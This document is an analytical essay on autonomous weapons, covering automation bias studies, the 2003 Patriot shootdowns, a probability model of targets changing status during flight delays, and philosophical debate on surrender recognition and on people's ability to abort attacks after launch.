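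In an early experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated directions even though they could have checked them against other instruments. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people who faced the same events with and without an automated aid, and found that the aid caused the errors of omission. But people with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly, so removing it would lose that benefit. Cummings mentions one remedy with experimental support, which is to require people to justify their decisions afterwards. In flight simulations, this reduced errors of both omission and commission.

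*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

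When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 66.7% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in telling enemies from civilians fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Some reversals spared people whom the participant had been about to kill, so the reversals show deference to the robot rather than a general readiness to fire. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

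Future army officers did much better at a different task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

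Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, percentages that are low partly because the AI's advice was often correct. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences between the groups. They suspect West Point's training in AI and decision-making explains the gap but can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

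Training alone may not prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The West Point comparison's figures for the general public come from an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In that experiment, the people who had done best in the practice rounds changed their answers about 20% of the time when the researchers described the AI as thoroughly tested, and 16% of the time when they described it as still in testing.

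People deferred to the AI much more in the drone simulations than in the aircraft task. The samples and procedures differed in many ways, but the gap may reflect how easily participants could check the AI's answer. The West Point figures for the aircraft task come from the easier rounds, in which participants could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the AI was wrong. Holbrook's participants, in the drone simulations, had only their memory of a briefly shown image. If this explains the gap, a supervisor who can see live video of a target is much more likely to object than one who receives only the word "truck".

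Cadets and the public both also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some may simply have been confident in their first answer. This matters if the machine recommends an abort. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing. On either account, the ship's computers held information that should have stopped the attack.

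None of these experiments reproduces a veto, and in both recent ones the software gave an assessment and then waited for an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, which a supervisor makes by staying silent. No public experiment seems to have put soldiers in charge of machine-selected strikes that go ahead unless someone objects. But a method for studying the timing of interventions exists in other fields. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) had people supervise a simulated robot in a tunnel and recorded when they stepped in, for comparison with the time of each planned failure. A military version could add a point of no return and count how many people acted before it.

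### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Patriot missiles still hit two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

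On the night of 22 March, the Patriot's computer classified a Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew queried its identification transponder, received no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the transponder had a fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown that the aircraft was friendly.

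*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes. It also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Cummings wrote that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but the British inquiry, which had access to witness statements, found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The inquiry's figure is better for this case, and it makes the training look worse, because a crew with a minute could have waited for the aircraft's path to change. Ten seconds would have left little time for anything except trusting the machine.

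Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, people now had to approve an attack rather than veto it, but the same command served for both "prepare" and "fire". When radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

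This second case is close to a pure test of aborting after launch. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it found that there was enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18. His objection is convincing, because evidence on a screen makes an abort possible only if someone understands it. To abort in time, the director had to realize that a missile was in the air, that its supposed target did not exist and that a friendly aircraft was nearby.

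After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that approval would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived. He accepts that defenders need a high level of automation when many missiles come at once.

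The army also added such incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. An army general described the task to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The supervisor of a drone that circles for hours usually has longer to act than a Patriot crew, but faces the same boredom.

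### Attacks that people called off

People sometimes stop weapons in flight. The Israeli military has released videos that it describes as showing operators steering missiles away after civilians came into view. The videos suggest that an attentive operator with live video can abort an attack in its last seconds. But a military chooses which videos to release and has little reason to publish those in which the operator noticed too late. For the Tomahawk, the public evidence consists of tests, with no confirmed case of anyone calling off a combat strike in flight.

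Calculating a success rate would require knowing how often someone had both a reason and the means to abort, and how often they did so in time. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft, but that gives a rate of mistaken attacks and leaves out threats that crews correctly decided not to engage. Inquiries usually follow disasters and seldom successful aborts, which is the opposite problem from the Israeli videos.

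Laboratory results cannot fill this gap because no lives are at stake in the laboratory. Fear might make a soldier fire sooner than a student would, but the prospect of killing real civilians might also make the soldier check more carefully. A supervisor in combat may also need a superior's permission to abort, or may have spent months watching the machine perform correctly. Crews that fly munitions with live video probably already have better evidence in their recordings, which would show when civilians came into view and when, if ever, someone sent the command to stop.

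## How does delay make a justified attack wrong?

An attack that was justified at noon can be wrong by evening, most directly because the target has changed. A soldier who raises both hands or passes out from a wound can become *hors de combat* within seconds, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. Once the owner gets it back and loads it with furniture, it is a civilian object again, although it looks the same from above.

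Civilians may also arrive beside a target that has not changed, as the refugees did at the fuel depot, and the expected harm to them may make the attack disproportionate.

Sometimes only the reason for attacking disappears. Sparrow and Lucas imagine an attack on a base full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. They consider the attack disproportionate because they count combatants' deaths, which the law usually doesn't, as well as civilians'. If a slow weapon were launched before the agreement and arrived after it, the soldiers' deaths would achieve just as little.

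A weapon that can strike more than once may itself cause the change that makes a further attack wrong. If a drone drops a grenade on a squad and then looks for another target, the people it finds may be those it has just wounded. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) defends many uses of autonomous weapons but accepts that they arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognize people who are out of the fight. As an alternative, he suggests using them in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes.

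### Why a warship is a steadier target than a truck

Some objects are military because of what they are, such as warships, tanks and military radars. Others are military because of where they are or how someone uses them, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross or a hotel that houses troops for a week. By the next day, the hotel may have tourists in it again, while a warship will still be a military object. This is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

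People's status changes more readily than that of either, partly because it changes one person at a time. Sparrow and Lucas point out that it is rarely possible to attack some of the people on a ship without endangering everyone aboard, so the ethics and law of naval war mostly treat the vessel as a unit. A captain can surrender for the whole crew, but each soldier in a platoon has a separate status. If each of 30 soldiers independently has a 1% chance of surrendering or being incapacitated in a given hour, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will do so.

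Even a warship can stop being a legitimate target if its captain surrenders, an earlier hit leaves it helpless, or it starts serving as a hospital ship. A merchant ship is more like the truck, because its status depends on whether it is carrying enemy troops or otherwise helping the enemy's military effort.

### A model of how targets change

If a target loses its status at a constant rate *r* per hour and never regains it, the chance that it has lost its status after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The rates below are invented for illustration. The slower rate might suit a warship in mid-ocean, and the faster rate might suit a requisitioned truck, which would keep its military role for two hours on average.

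| Delay between launch and strike | Slow change (*r* = 0.01) | Fast change (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 8% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 95% |
| 3 days | 51% | Nearly 100% |

On these figures, a ten-minute flight towards the truck is riskier than a six-hour voyage towards the warship.

According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the HARM, a missile that homes in on air-defence sites, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation, while the Harpy drone can search for similar targets for 2.5 hours. At the faster rate, the chance that a target has changed is 4% for the missile and 71% for the drone. This comparison overstates the Harpy's risk, though, because the drone attacks radars that are transmitting, and those are probably still in use.

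Being able to abort an attack lowers the risk. If people successfully abort a fraction *a* of the attacks whose targets have changed, the chance of a wrong strike is (1 − *a*)(1 − e^(−*rt*)). With the 34% success rate from the earlier invented example, the six-hour risk falls from 95% to 63% for the truck and from 6% to 4% for the warship.

In practice *a* depends on how closely someone is watching. Suppose a crew watches the truck continuously, has a perfect link and needs 50 seconds to abort. Only a change in the last 50 seconds can lead to a wrong strike. The chance of a wrong strike is at most 0.7%, whether the flight lasts ten minutes or three days. The age of the crew's information therefore matters more than the time since launch.

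The assumption that a target never regains its status is wrong for many trucks. If a truck alternates between carrying troops for an average of two hours and doing civilian work for an average of six, the chance that it is doing civilian work six hours after launch is 74%, not 95%. The chance then levels off at 75%, the same as for any such truck at a random time, so what the crew saw before launch no longer helps them predict what the truck is doing.

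The model also describes a particular target that somebody chose before launch, whereas a weapon that searches for its own target strikes whoever is there when it arrives. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, points out that the risk of hitting surrendered troops doesn't grow in proportion to the delay, because someone eventually takes them into custody and they leave the battlefield. If soldiers surrender at a rate of 0.01 per hour and their captors collect them after two hours on average, only about 2% of the soldiers in the area at any time have surrendered, even after three days. But if an autonomous weapon is searching for targets far ahead of its own army, there may be nobody to collect prisoners. The share of people in the area who have surrendered then keeps rising, as in the table.

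A constant rate is also unrealistic. Soldiers often surrender in groups, when their position collapses or their leaders give up, so the risk may stay low for days and then jump within an hour.

### Tragedy or crime

We can't tell from these percentages whether anybody has acted wrongly. Sparrow and Lucas start from a familiar case, in which a crewed submarine fires a torpedo at an enemy warship and the warship surrenders before the torpedo arrives. They call its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. A captain who fires on a ship that has already clearly surrendered, however, commits a war crime.

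Sparrow and Lucas ask whether an armed submarine without a crew is more like a torpedo or the ship that fires it. If it is a weapon, like the torpedo, the officer who sends it out acts legitimately unless they know that the intended targets have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. The chance that this will happen later doesn't make the launch wrong. If the submarine is a vessel, it must be able to detect for itself whether its target has surrendered or become helpless. Sparrow and Lucas add that a delay of days rather than hours might make us less sure that the submarine, considered as a weapon, is discriminating enough to be ethical.

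Sparrow and Lucas leave open which description is right. In 2016 legal writers were moving towards treating uncrewed craft above a certain size as vessels, and Sparrow and Lucas thought this was more natural the more a craft was controlled by its own computer and the more roles it could perform. Treating craft as vessels would also bring duties that nobody expects of a cruise missile, such as helping people lost at sea. Some existing systems are hard to classify, such as the American CAPTOR, in service since 1979, which is moored in deep water, listens for enemy submarines and fires a torpedo at them. Most people would call it a mine, but a standard manual on naval warfare notes that it is arguably a system for delivering a weapon rather than a weapon itself.

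Whether an uncrewed submarine is labelled a weapon or a vessel matters because the label determines which event counts as the launch. Suppose the submarine leaves port on 1 March and fires a torpedo on 12 April at a frigate that surrendered on 11 April. If the submarine is a weapon, its operators launched the attack on 1 March, when the frigate was a legitimate target. If it is a vessel, the attack was launched when the torpedo was fired, a day after the surrender. The frigate's crew are in the same position either way, so the label seems a poor guide to what they are owed.

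A better test would be whether anyone or anything could have checked the frigate between its surrender and the strike. A torpedo a minute from impact has almost no time to check, but a submarine with sonar and a periscope had a day. This test also has a weakness, because a navy could avoid the duty to check by building the submarine without a periscope. Wood resolves this by arguing that a system's limitations never excuse its users, but instead restrict where they may use it.

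Wood would call the submarine a weapon no matter how sophisticated it became. In his view, autonomous weapons are not agents and cannot attack anyone in the legal or philosophical sense. They execute a process that a person started, much as a shell follows its trajectory. This view supports the comparison with the torpedo, but it also means that whoever launches the weapon has to judge everything likely to follow.

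A longer delay makes it harder to call an attack on a surrendered ship a tragedy. A captain who fires at a frigate ten minutes away usually has no reason to expect it to surrender before it is hit. An officer who sends a submarine to hunt for six weeks against a losing navy should expect some ships to surrender, without knowing which. Like the captain, the officer can truthfully claim not to have known that the target would surrender, but can't claim that surrenders were unlikely.

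Wood has a possible answer, because he thinks using a weapon can be right even if it will predictably strike the wrong people. He imagines a command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill all of them. An armed drone would kill three to five, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone and, other things being equal, must. The same reasoning could favour a slow submarine that occasionally sinks a surrendered ship, if the alternative would kill more people who are protected from attack. It would not justify using the submarine when a crewed ship or a shorter mission would have achieved the same aim.

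### Is there a point at which the delay is too long?

Sparrow distinguishes between weapons on a tight leash and weapons on a long one. A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that its user can see at launch, so the user can make sure that none of them is surrendering. A weapon on a long leash may search for a long time or have wide freedom to choose its target, like a submarine that attacks any military ship in a large area.

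Even a torpedo, his example of a tight leash, involves a considerable delay, since the US Navy's heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range. He thinks it is wrong to launch a system that might strike a target months later even if the target has surrendered by then. Neither he nor Lucas says where between 40 minutes and several months a delay becomes too long.

No single time limit can be right for every target. If the highest acceptable chance of a change is 5%, the longest acceptable delay in the model is about five hours at the slow rate and six minutes at the fast one. If it is 1%, the limits are about an hour at the slow rate and 72 seconds at the fast one. The risk rises smoothly at both rates, with no jump that could serve as a natural limit.

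Sparrow seriously considers setting a maximum risk instead of a maximum delay, which solves part of this problem. But the acceptable risk depends on what is at stake. People might accept a 5% chance of hitting a surrendered ship to stop a bombardment of a city, but not to sink a barge carrying spare parts.

Sparrow also offers a reason to think that a long leash is different in kind. When a weapon chooses its own target, no human has assessed whether that target has surrendered. If attackers owe the duty to take precautions to the particular person whose life is at risk, rather than to possible victims in general, a low average risk calculated before launch may not be enough. This would give a principled boundary, but it would depend on whether anyone has looked at the target rather than on the length of the delay. A weapon could cross it after two minutes by choosing among 40 vehicles that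 nobody had examined, while a missile sent towards one identified frigate three days away would not cross it, even though the information behind the attack would be very old.

The boundary may also rule out too much. Artillery crews routinely fire at positions without assessing each person there, and Wood notes that pilots who strafe the same position repeatedly have almost no way to tell whether the first pass left wounded soldiers behind. He argues that their legal duty is less demanding than that of infantry in the trench, because it depends on the information reasonably available to them. Under the strict form of Sparrow's argument, much of this ordinary practice would be wrong too, though Sparrow leaves open whether the duty is owed to particular people.

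He also argues that if these systems are weapons, and launching one counts as attacking everything it might strike, then the chance of attacking a surrendered unit grows with the number of possible targets, however well the machine recognizes surrender. If 100 ships fit the profile and each independently has a 1% chance of having surrendered, there is a 63% chance that at least one has. It seems a stretch to say that the user has attacked a ship the weapon never approached. But the argument explains why a long delay and a wide search are worse together, since more targets can come into range.

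Mines offer a precedent for both sides. Critics can point out that anti-personnel mines are illegal in many countries partly because no one controls whom they hit. Supporters can reply that anti-tank mines and anchored naval mines remain lawful although they cannot recognize surrender. An international convention of 1907 prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. The one-hour limit is morally arbitrary, but a fixed limit is easy to state and to build into a mine. A limit for autonomous weapons would probably also have to be chosen by agreement, and be shorter for attacks on trucks than for attacks on warships.

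### Recognizing surrender

When nobody is supervising a weapon, only its own sensors can detect that the target has surrendered. In 2015, Sparrow gave two reasons to expect that recognizing surrender would remain difficult for machines for perhaps several decades. One was that it is easier to pick out a soldier in smoke and poor light than to tell that the soldier has left cover, dropped a weapon and raised both hands. Computer vision has improved so much since then that this reason is now considerably weaker.

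Sparrow's other reason has held up better. The signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognizing surrender means recognizing an intention. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves under enemy control, and to make this so clear to the enemy that missing it would be unreasonable. A machine would have to distinguish that intention from a trick. If a drone spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise them whenever it appears and pick up their rifles once it has gone. Even a sincere surrender poses a problem, because a drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks people who surrendered to a drone would be entitled to rejoin the fight if no troops came to collect them within a reasonable time.

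Surrender is easier to recognize with some kinds of target. According to Sparrow, a tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a submarine can surface and fly a white flag. He found no widely accepted signal for aircraft, although Wood, citing the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions' protocols, says pilots can waggle their wings. The hardest case at sea may be a ship too badly damaged to signal. Sparrow and Lucas think it would be morally wrong, if not illegal, to attack a ship that can no longer fight, and observe that people can sometimes recognize this condition from their general knowledge of the world.

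The surrender beacon mentioned earlier would remove much of this work, but Sparrow doubts that it could protect everyone on land. Insurgents are unlikely to carry one. Armies could rely on the beacon alone only if they treated anyone without an active one as still fighting, including soldiers whose beacon had broken.

Wood replies that no mind-reading is necessary. The law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so those who surrender must make that intention clear. They must also stop fighting. He argues that machines can reliably recognize patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some weapons already do. His evidence for existing weapons is thin. He cites reports, without error rates, that South Korean sentry systems can recognize several signs of surrender.

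Wood is right that attackers do not have to guess at hidden intentions, but public signals can be ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. It also warns that a soldier laying down a weapon and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor.

Sparrow considers three standards that the machine might have to meet: the actual performance of soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the harm of war should accept a machine that matches real soldiers, because a slightly better one would save lives. Someone who thinks that surrendered people have a right not to be attacked should demand at least the reasonable effort already expected of soldiers. Heller (2023) argues that bias, fear and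 physical limits badly distort human decisions in combat, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. If so, machines will meet the lowest standard first, but the fact that soldiers often perform badly doesn't show that surrendered people are owed no better.

### Early human decisions and late machine ones

Delay gives machines an advantage over people because machines can act on more recent information. A commander who launched a weapon six hours ago may have decided carefully, but on information that is now six hours old, while a camera 100 metres from the target shows the current situation. Even if the machine's judgement is mediocre, it might be better than an excellent judgement based on outdated information. Wood also expects machines to judge people's wounds more reliably as their optics and image recognition improve.

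The model gives a rough idea of how good the camera would have to be. Suppose software cancels an attack when it detects that the target has lost its status, and it detects 70% of such changes. For the fast-changing target, the risk after six hours falls from 95% to about 29%. That is still much higher than the 8% risk of a ten-minute flight without any recheck. To match the shorter flight, the software would have to detect about 92% of the changes.

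A weapon's camera may detect raised hands, a motionless body or a crowd of civilians, but it cannot detect that a ceasefire began an hour ago or that a truck has been returned to its owner. People at headquarters are more likely to know about the ceasefire, and perhaps nobody on the attacking side knows about the truck. Onboard sensing is therefore most useful for detecting surrender and wounds, and a radio link is most useful for reporting changes in the wider war.

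The benefit also depends on what the software is allowed to do. If a person has chosen the target and the software can only cancel the strike, its mistakes may waste an attack but cannot direct it at anyone else. If the software can also choose a new target, it may spare a surrendered crew and then attack a truck that nobody has checked.

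## Does it matter morally that nobody can change their mind after launch?

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he felt that a man holding up his trousers was a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) takes the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who pointed out that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill people in such situations. The man had not surrendered and was not out of the fight.

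Here the target is as lawful as before and only the attacker's willingness to kill has changed, unlike when a ship surrenders or a truck goes back to its owner. If Orwell had launched a munition an hour earlier that had no receiver, and it had found the same man, Orwell's change of heart would have made no difference. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that would be a moral loss.

### The Argument from Human Agency

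The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that it would matter morally if nobody could change their mind after launch. He restated this argument, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency, in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022).

Human agency includes the ability to refuse, and soldiers have often not engaged the enemy even when ordered to. An autonomous weapon has only what Leveringhaus calls artificial agency, which means that it interacts with and changes its surroundings but cannot refuse. Its programmer makes a large choice, such as to attack enemy combatants in a certain area, and the weapon then makes a "micro-choice" about which combatant to attack. The micro-choice may be unpredictable, but once the weapon has chosen, it will carry out its programming.

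If a weapon operates with the human out of the loop, no person is involved when it delivers force, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus considers this a loss because killing is rarely morally desirable, even when it is permissible.

The argument doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes, since Leveringhaus assumes for the sake of argument that it can tell combatants from civilians. It also doesn't require the weapon to be a decision-maker in the full sense. Heller objects that many critics treat these weapons as if they decided whom to kill, but Leveringhaus's journal article *What's So Bad about Killer Robots?* (2016) describes them as carrying out their programmers' decisions. He objects that the programmers decided earlier, without seeing the person who would die, and can't take the decision back.

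Put this way, the argument is more about whether people can call off an attack than about autonomy. It applies in part to a cruise missile that nobody can recall, and much less to an autonomous munition that accepts an abort command until its final dive.

A radio link alone would not preserve the kind of refusal Orwell made, because he relented in response to what he saw. To keep what Leveringhaus values, the weapon would also have to show people the target and leave them enough time to react.

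### Three challenges to the argument

One of three challenges Leveringhaus considers is that enemy combatants have no moral claim to be spared, so it is unclear what is wrong with a weapon that never spares them. He replies that morality involves more than rights. Pity, empathy and mercy can give soldiers good reasons not to kill, particularly as many combatants who die have done nothing and were just in the wrong place at the wrong time.

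This reply is convincing, since people also admire a creditor for forgiving a debt when they don't think the debtor had a right to forgiveness. But it limits the argument. If sparing the soldier would have been a kindness that nobody owed him, the weapon's inability to show kindness does not violate his rights.

Another objection is that older weapons already make it hard to call off an attack. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus answers that these pilots still had to decide whether to push the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. However, whoever deploys the weapon has also pushed a button. The real differences are that the pilot has coordinates for a particular target and that the bomb lands about half a minute after release, while a loitering munition may search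 for hours. Leveringhaus partly accepts the objection, saying that if people can hardly ever override a weapon in practice, many established weapons are more troubling than we usually assume.

The last challenge is that autonomous weapons might save lives. Nobody has a strict duty to spare an enemy combatant, so a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of human agency. Leveringhaus concedes this and notes that it makes his argument weaker than objections based on human dignity, which would not allow such a trade-off. He concludes that his argument raises the "justificatory bar" for autonomous weapons but does not categorically forbid them. Their defenders must show that the humanitarian gains are high.

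He doesn't say how high the bar is. Suppose that in some campaign soldiers would kill 1,000 enemy combatants, spare another 20 out of pity and accidentally kill 60 civilians. Weapons that nobody can call off would kill all 1,020 combatants but only 40 civilians. Either way, 1,060 people die, so if only the number of deaths matters, saving one more civilian would be enough to justify the weapons. With a high bar, they would have to save considerably more. Only the value of human choice itself, apart from the lives it spares, could justify requiring that extra margin. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Leveringhaus calls human agency at the point of force "essential for retaining our humanity", but that doesn't settle how many lives it is worth.

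### A permission to kill is not a duty to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, give another reason to value choice. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. In a companion piece, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they call the harm that the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor". They consider the gap between the two essential to keeping war humane, and weapons programmed to attack every lawful target they found would close that gap.

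An army could still show restraint by deciding before launch whom to spare, for example by programming a weapon to ignore soldiers who are retreating or asleep. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such weapons would weaken their argument, but note that the restraint would still follow preset rules. It would also cover only the kinds of people someone had thought of in advance, so it would probably not protect a soldier who is holding up his trousers.

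Their other argument is about dignity. They say that people need to feel that nobody has fixed their fate in advance, and that once a machine replaces the soldier, neither the attacker nor the target can reasonably believe that a different outcome is still possible. This goes too far, because the only certainty is that no person will relent. A target can still hide, and Leveringhaus stresses that nobody can predict whom such a weapon will attack.

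It is also unclear whether the possibility of mercy comforts people. In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) suggests that facing a human killer can be worse, because the victim knows the killer could take pity and won't. Death by machine might be more like death in a natural disaster. People could plausibly react either way, and neither side offers evidence of which reaction is more common.

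Shany and Shereshevsky think it doesn't matter why someone relents, whether from compassion, confusion or a whim. This helps them avoid Heller's objection that in combat anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good. But it also makes the value of choice harder to explain, since a choice made on a whim doesn't seem worth many lives.

Heller's objection has less force against a power to abort, because this power still allows mercy but removes most opportunities for cruelty. A soldier with a rifle can act on pity or rage, but a supervisor who can only cancel strikes cannot order an extra one. An enraged supervisor could still refuse to cancel a strike that should not go ahead, and a biased or panicked one could cancel a strike that friendly troops need.

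A weapon built to refuse unlawful attacks could prevent a person from breaking the law, but commentary from the University of Southern Denmark points out that this is different from enabling the person to comply with it. The same distinction applies to mercy, because a weapon that spared one target in 50 at random would save lives without anyone showing mercy.

Shany and Shereshevsky, like Leveringhaus, do not call for an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their concerns. They also think that when software only recommends targets, even a constrained human choice could satisfy their concern about dignity. A ten-second veto that operators hardly ever used might therefore be enough, although it would save very few people.

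### MacIntosh's case for a weapon beyond recall

MacIntosh thinks it can be rational and moral to activate a weapon that nobody can stop. He imagines a user who wants to do the right thing, respects the law of war and deliberates as long as the situation allows. This user maximizes moral expected utility. For each available action, they multiply the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total.

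MacIntosh disputes that this person should always reconsider just before the weapon kills. A last look may prevent a mistake, but he describes more than a dozen kinds of case in which he thinks it has a downside or a human decision at that point would make things worse.

In the simplest case, a commander sees the situation most clearly at launch and expects confusion or temptation later. In another, the immediate horror of an attack hides its long-term benefits. MacIntosh's example is the traditional justification for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that it would save more lives than it took. He takes no position on whether that was the actual reason, but says that if the justification was sound, nobody should have radioed the planes to turn back.

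Other cases concern the people who would have to decide. Killing may traumatize operators, or coarsen them so that they do wrong more easily later. MacIntosh also imagines several operators who, like a firing squad, each launch a drone at a target that ought to die. If they can work out whose drone is likely to be the fatal one, that operator may recall it, then the next may do the same, until nobody carries out the attack.

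Precommitment means limiting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. Someone who drives to a party might hand over their car keys on arrival, knowing that after a few drinks they will feel fit to drive. Launching a weapon that cannot receive an abort order is a similar step. Two hours into the flight, the crew may be under fire, a nervous superior may be pressuring them by phone, or a false report may place a school bus near the target. Any of these could lead them to abort an attack that should go ahead.

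Whether an abort channel saves lives depends partly on how often crews use it needlessly. In an invented example, a force launches 100 munitions at rocket launchers that are about to fire on a town. In three cases a good reason to abort emerges, and each of those strikes would kill six civilians, or 18 in total. With an abort channel, the crews stop all three strikes but also abort ten others needlessly. Each of those ten launchers then kills four people in the town, or 40 in total, so more people die than would have died without the channel. If the crews make only four needless aborts, 16 people die, slightly fewer than the 18 who would die without the channel.

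MacIntosh gives no figures for how often people abort without good reason. The experiments on automation bias give his worry only limited support, because participants mostly deferred too much to the machine, though they sometimes rejected correct advice.

Precommitment also makes sense only if the earlier decision is the better one. The driver knows that alcohol will impair their judgement, but a commander usually doesn't know that a future supervisor's judgement will be worse. The commander may launch in a hurry, under fire, while the supervisor two hours later is calm and better informed. Judgement may well be best at launch for a weapon that strikes within three minutes, but this is much less plausible for a submarine that hunts for six weeks.

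A force could also guard against bad second thoughts in milder ways, by giving the power to abort to someone far from the fighting or by requiring a second person to agree. These precautions would stop some needless aborts while still allowing necessary ones, although getting a second person's agreement would take time that a fast weapon might not allow.

### Threats that nobody can take back

Giving up the power to abort can also make a threat more credible. A threat won't deter an enemy who expects the attacker to back down. MacIntosh's extreme example is a doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically no matter what anyone wants at the time.

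MacIntosh acknowledges the familiar objection that once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat does harm without achieving its purpose. If there will be no later conflicts, it can't even protect the attacker's reputation. He answers that people who adopt a strategy can come to care about carrying it out, so that following through no longer conflicts with what they want. This may explain how retaliation could be rational for the attacker, but it doesn't give the people killed a reason to accept it.

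The argument applies to few of the weapons in this debate. A threat deters only enemies who know about it, so leaving the receiver out of a drone that secretly hunts a truck deters nobody. After launch, the inability to abort can even make an enemy less willing to give in, because surrendering can stop the strike only if the attacker can recall the weapon.

### When a change of mind rests on new facts

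MacIntosh thinks a commander should reconsider an attack after launch if they discover that many more people will die than they predicted, and he accepts that staying alert to such discoveries can be a moral duty. But if the commander knew at launch that compassion would later tempt them to stop, MacIntosh doesn't count that compassion as a reason to stop, because they have already taken it into account. When a slow weapon can't be recalled, its user may have a duty to warn the target if the warning can arrive before the weapon does.

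The distinction between good and bad second thoughts is sound, but if the weapon has no receiver, neither a frightened crew nor a crew that has just seen a column of refugees can call off the attack. To justify leaving out the receiver, the user has to show that the expected harm from bad second thoughts is greater than the expected benefit from good ones.

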